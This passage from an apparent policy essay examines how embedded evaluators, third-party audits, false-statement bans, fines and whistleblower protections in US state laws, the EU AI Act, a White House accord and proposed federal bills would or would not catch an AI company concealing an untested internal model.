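Amodei accepts much of the case against self-reporting. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The evaluators would have a right to publish. According to Krywko, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

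Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet the access to people that Chiodo wants for auditors seems likely to lead to some of these friendships.

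Amodei cites the government supervisors who work inside some large banks, but they are an awkward precedent. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that supervisors had been too deferential, and one person he interviewed had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Evaluators who work inside an AI company by invitation have less protection than those supervisors, who worked for a public authority and could not be dismissed by the banks.

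Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this last point about METR and answers the title's question "No." METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that the money was meant for METR.

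The funding trail is the weakest part of this case, since several steps separate the donors from METR's findings. The social ties are better documented, and Gyges sensibly suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Anthropic's freedom to end the arrangement is harder to fix, because METR can't change it.

Anthropic has since brought in two quite different kinds of evaluator. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points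 out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because pooled and government funding, which Anthropic says would be better, are not yet available. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Because Accenture relies on Claude and helps clients adopt AI, it has a reason to want Claude to look safe, but also a reason to find out if it isn't.

METR takes no fee. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work there from August to October took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews and a study of internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

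The first results give some support to both sides. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, so eleven weeks in the company's building had not stopped it from dissenting, though friendships may take longer to affect an auditor's judgment. The redactions are more troubling. Edwards had predicted that they would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative and, according to METR, described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information from competitors may well slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular cut.

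METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though it thinks the figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. It published a table of the important evidence for this estimate that it could and could not discuss. A referee whom Anthropic did not appoint could go further by reading the unredacted version and ruling on whether each redaction met the agreed grounds.

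*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. A legal duty to host evaluators could stop a developer from removing them altogether. But if the developer still chose them, it could replace a critical team with a friendlier one, as Gujarat's factories could under the old system.

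## What do current laws and agreements assume about AI companies?

American laws mostly require frontier AI developers to publish information about their safety work and ban them from making false statements about it. No American law yet requires them to host embedded evaluators. Only one, an Illinois statute, requires them to hire an auditor, and that requirement does not take effect until 2028.

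California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws. Their main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model it releases, and tell the state about serious incidents. If it assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, it must also regularly send the state a summary of those assessments. The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power to ask questions, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

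| Law or agreement | Who picks the auditor | Access the company must give | Maximum fine for false statements | Protection for insiders | Who can inspect without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No audit required | None beyond its own reports | $1 million | Safety staff, who can sue | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No audit required | None beyond its own reports | $1 million, then $3 million | None in this law | Nobody under this law |
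| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | The company | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Safety staff | Nobody under this law |
| EU AI Act (fines for developers possible since August 2026) | The company for routine evaluations, the regulator for its own | Documents, information and the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Employees and contractors, among others | The regulator can demand a model and fine a refusal |
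| White House accord (2026) | The company | None announced | None announced | None announced | Nobody |

### California's "trust but verify"

California's legislators first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual independent audits from 2026. According to the California Legislature's summary, it would also have let the attorney general see the unredacted reports on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The California State Assembly later recorded that he accepted the risks were real but stressed the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

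The experts who then advised Newsom described their approach as "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is meant to put that approach into practice. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

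The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. A company sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, chooses its safeguards and writes the reports. It can also propose its own "reasonable" schedule for sending the state summaries of internal risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries and reviews incident reports, but the law gives it no power to test a model, question staff or visit a data centre. A company has to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it could apparently comply by disclosing that it involved none.

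The attorney general can sue, and could presumably use the office's ordinary powers to investigate a company it already suspected. That suspicion would have to come from an insider, an incident that outsiders noticed, or a contradiction between the company's own documents. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from an apparent contradiction of this kind.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without third-party verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The group quotes the governor's own experts, who wrote that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". Singer and colleagues are more favourable, but they write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.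 Some of the contributors have since taken jobs that give them an interest in the outcome. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and one adviser at OpenAI.

SB 53's ban on false statements relies less on developers' honesty than the rest of the law does. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, and a large developer must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

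Suppose the invented developer tells the state that it tested every model before staff used it, but at least one went untested. If a well-hidden bug caused the omission, the statement was honest and probably reasonable, so the company probably did nothing illegal. If it happened because nobody had decided which team should score new models, the managers may have believed the statement, but a court could easily find it unreasonable to make it without checking. The law therefore covers negligence as well as deception. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, which helps because outsiders can rarely prove intent.

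Legislators had weakened the bill before it passed. The California Legislature's analysis of the changes lists the good-faith exemption, a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. An earlier version would also have made companies publish their risk assessments for models they use internally, but under the final law they send confidential summaries to the state.

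### New York's amendments

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a final version much closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final version cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

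New York's earlier rule on false statements, as the National Law Review describes it, banned misleading omissions as well as misleading statements, but only if the company acted knowingly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, uses California's wording. It drops the knowledge requirement, which makes careless statements punishable, but it no longer mentions omissions. If the invented developer gave New York a register and called it complete, that would be a false statement. If it published reports on some of its models and left out the thirteenth, the state would have to argue that the omission made the reports misleading.

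The amended law also has no section protecting whistleblowers, though the earlier one did. Employees still have New York's general whistleblower law.

New York's advantage is that it has officials dedicated to enforcing the rules. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will register large developers, charge them for its running costs and write regulations, which may include further reporting duties. The attorney general has also set up a separate enforcement team, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). These officials will probably read companies' reports more closely than an emergency agency with many other jobs would. But the law doesn't mention audits or inspections, so they will be relying on what the companies choose to report.

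### Illinois adds an auditor

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

That part of the law contains the ban on false statements, so an auditor who takes the wording seriously should consider whether the company has told the truth about its safety work, as well as whether it has published the right documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the auditor to describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and report what kind of information the audit drew on. A careful reader could tell from this last item whether the auditor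 had seen any computing records.

But the company picks and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but a strict auditor could still lose business, as in Gujarat.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The law doesn't state who decides what is necessary. It also doesn't mention interviews, tests of models or unannounced visits, so an auditor who wants those will have to argue that the entitlement covers them. To protect its secrets, the company can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Without notes, an auditor would find it hard to compare a register of models with several months of computing invoices,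 a check that could reveal a model missing from the register.

The company also decides what outsiders read. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and it must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials receive the redacted copy too. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the full report. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain it sometimes, because the law exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public-records requests. Officials might get the full report by suing, but they would first need grounds. California's vetoed bill would have given the attorney general the full text.

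The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditors don't have any yet. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes efforts to create them. In 2026 California asked a state agency to bring together groups to write standards for independent verifiers. It also passed a measure that creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from doing the work. Virginia's legislators commissioned a study on licensing, and the Coalition, which advised on several of these measures, expects a bill in early 2027. A register could help Illinois as well as California if somebody checks the work of the auditors on it.

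Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a developer could eventually meet Illinois's requirements by complying with a federal law instead. The state would first have to designate that law as equivalent, and the law would have to require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

### The EU can demand answers

The European Commission's AI Office has powers that the American states lack. It can demand documents and information from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. If the answers are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk from one of the most powerful models, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The company then has to provide access, which can include source code.

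The Commission can fine a company that refuses access or answers a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Because the rule covers incomplete answers, a developer that lists twelve of its thirteen models when asked about all of them has broken it, even if every entry is accurate. The Commission can fine companies that act "intentionally or negligently", so it doesn't need to establish which.

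The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. Nobody can yet judge how firmly the office will use its powers. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening its case under the Digital Services Act, so a fine for an AI developer within a few months would have been unusually fast.

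Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine their most powerful models, unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they looked for evaluators early and found none who qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The company selects the evaluators and judges whether they qualify. A company that offered very restrictive terms might attract no suitable applicants.

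The AI Office also has to know what to ask about. Developers themselves must notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, much as states make their own nuclear declarations. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so the office might struggle to demand access to a model that only a company's staff use. The provisions on models also don't mention visits to offices or data centres, though the Act provides separate inspection powers for some finished AI products. Being able to ask for anything by letter puts the office in a stronger position than Californian officials, but a letter also gives the company time to prepare.

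### Fines and whistleblowers

The smallest company that the American audit and framework rules cover has annual revenue of $500 million, so it takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Under the earlier deterrence formula, even if auditors examine every developer every year and catch half of all violations, a $1 million penalty deters only cheating worth up to $1 million. If they catch one in ten, it deters only cheating worth up to about $110,000. Delaying a model's release by six weeks to test it could cost a frontier developer far more than either amount.

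European fines can be much larger. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That would deter cheating worth up to €600 million if the Commission caught half of violations, and up to about €67 million if it caught a tenth. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. In the American states, on the other hand, several violations could bring several fines, and a company caught lying might lose business worth much more than the fine.

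Financial law is stricter than the three state AI laws about lying to an auditor. Officers and directors of companies listed in the United States break securities law if they mislead the firm that audits the company's accounts. None of the state AI laws has a rule specifically about auditors. Their general bans on false statements are broad enough to cover what a company tells an auditor, at least about catastrophic risk or the safety framework, but no court has tested this.

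When an audit can't detect a violation, the state may learn of it only if an employee reports it. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish "covered employees" who report a violation or a serious danger, and both require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. That includes the safety team, but probably not an engineer in the research group who used the thirteenth model or the person in finance who paid for the computing. Those two might be the first to notice the violation, yet they would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

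California gives covered employees the stronger remedy. They can bring their own lawsuits over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the state laws. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The court can also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. The EU protects a wider group, including contractors, and since August 2026 its rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

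None of these laws offers whistleblowers a financial reward like those in American healthcare fraud cases, though California's would protect a developer's safety researcher from being fired for speaking up.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan reports that they also agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the same date. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The group of officials that negotiated the dates reports to the White House. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the SEC.

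Oddly, the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have written the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The companies write those standards themselves, choose the auditors and appoint their own boards. The accord still puts an auditor in place a year before Illinois requires one. Because the pledges are voluntary, the main penalty for breaking them is embarrassment, which a company would face if it announced a respected auditor in December and dismissed that auditor in March.

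Three bills in Congress would go much further, though none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent review. Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. Without such standards, an auditor may end up measuring a company against its own promises.

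Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which puts the burden of persuasion on the company rather than on officials. But because the requirement applies at release, it would not have covered the fictional developer's thirteenth model, which was never released to the public.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, only this one resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, though its evaluators would work for the government. That would change both who can dismiss them and the penalty for lying to them. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal official in an official matter is a crime, whereas a company that lies to a private auditor in Illinois risks a fine. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended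 harm that their models cause to third parties, so a company might have to pay even if no evaluator had found a problem. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### What the companies and their critics want

OpenAI supports mandatory audits, at least in part. At a meeting with lawmakers in September, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit proposal. CBS News describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill, while an industry trade group opposed it, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

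Anthropic has published a more detailed plan. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that, within six months of a law's passage, large developers regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish its own review, including a judgement on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also wants fines that rise with a company's global revenue and protection for contractors who report problems.

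Parts of this plan assume that companies will behave badly. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Under one of its options, a regulator could also penalise a company whose evaluator lacked the independence, time or access to do the job properly. This would give companies a reason to cooperate, which the Illinois law doesn't clearly do.

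Even so, the evaluator would work from reports the developer wrote and rely on the developer to identify its most capable models. The plan doesn't require anyone to check those answers against computing records. Anthropic and OpenAI would also gain from a general duty, since both already work with outside evaluators and some of their competitors do much less of this.

The main practical objection to mandatory audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. Anthropic says a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois rules to leave developers with few auditors to choose from, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. A law that forces companies to hire auditors before good ones exist could produce expensive reports of little value.

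That is a good reason to phase the duty in, as Illinois has done, but a weak one for waiting indefinitely, because few people will train for a profession with half a dozen possible clients who can all refuse an audit. Enforcement needs the same preparation. Hardly any employers published an audit under New York City's hiring-audit law.

### Would any of these laws find the thirteenth model?

In the worst version of the story, the invented developer's managers set out to deceive the authorities. California and New York would require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, but there would be no assessment to summarise for the six weeks in which nobody tested the thirteenth model. If the managers claimed to have tested everything, they would be breaking the law, but the state would need an insider's report to find out.

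An Illinois auditor would have a better chance. The law requires the audit to cover the company's compliance with its own framework, so an auditor could reasonably insist that computing records are needed to confirm that the company tested "every model". If the company refused to provide them, the auditor could report the refusal. A less persistent auditor could read the policy, check some of the twelve listed models and find that the company had "substantially complied". The company's managers would choose which kind of auditor to hire.

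The EU's AI Office could ask a company for a complete list of its models and threaten a large fine if the company left one out. But the Office would need some reason to doubt the list, and the company might argue that an internal model was outside the Office's authority. The White House accord would leave all of this to the company's contract with its auditor.

Lawmakers have therefore done the most about negligence. They punish careless statements, and Illinois will have auditors examine whether a company's internal controls work. They have also made deception illegal, but have given no one much power to discover it. In all three states, the company still decides which models to declare. In Illinois, it will also choose its auditor, restrict what the auditor can copy, and edit the report before the attorney general reads it.
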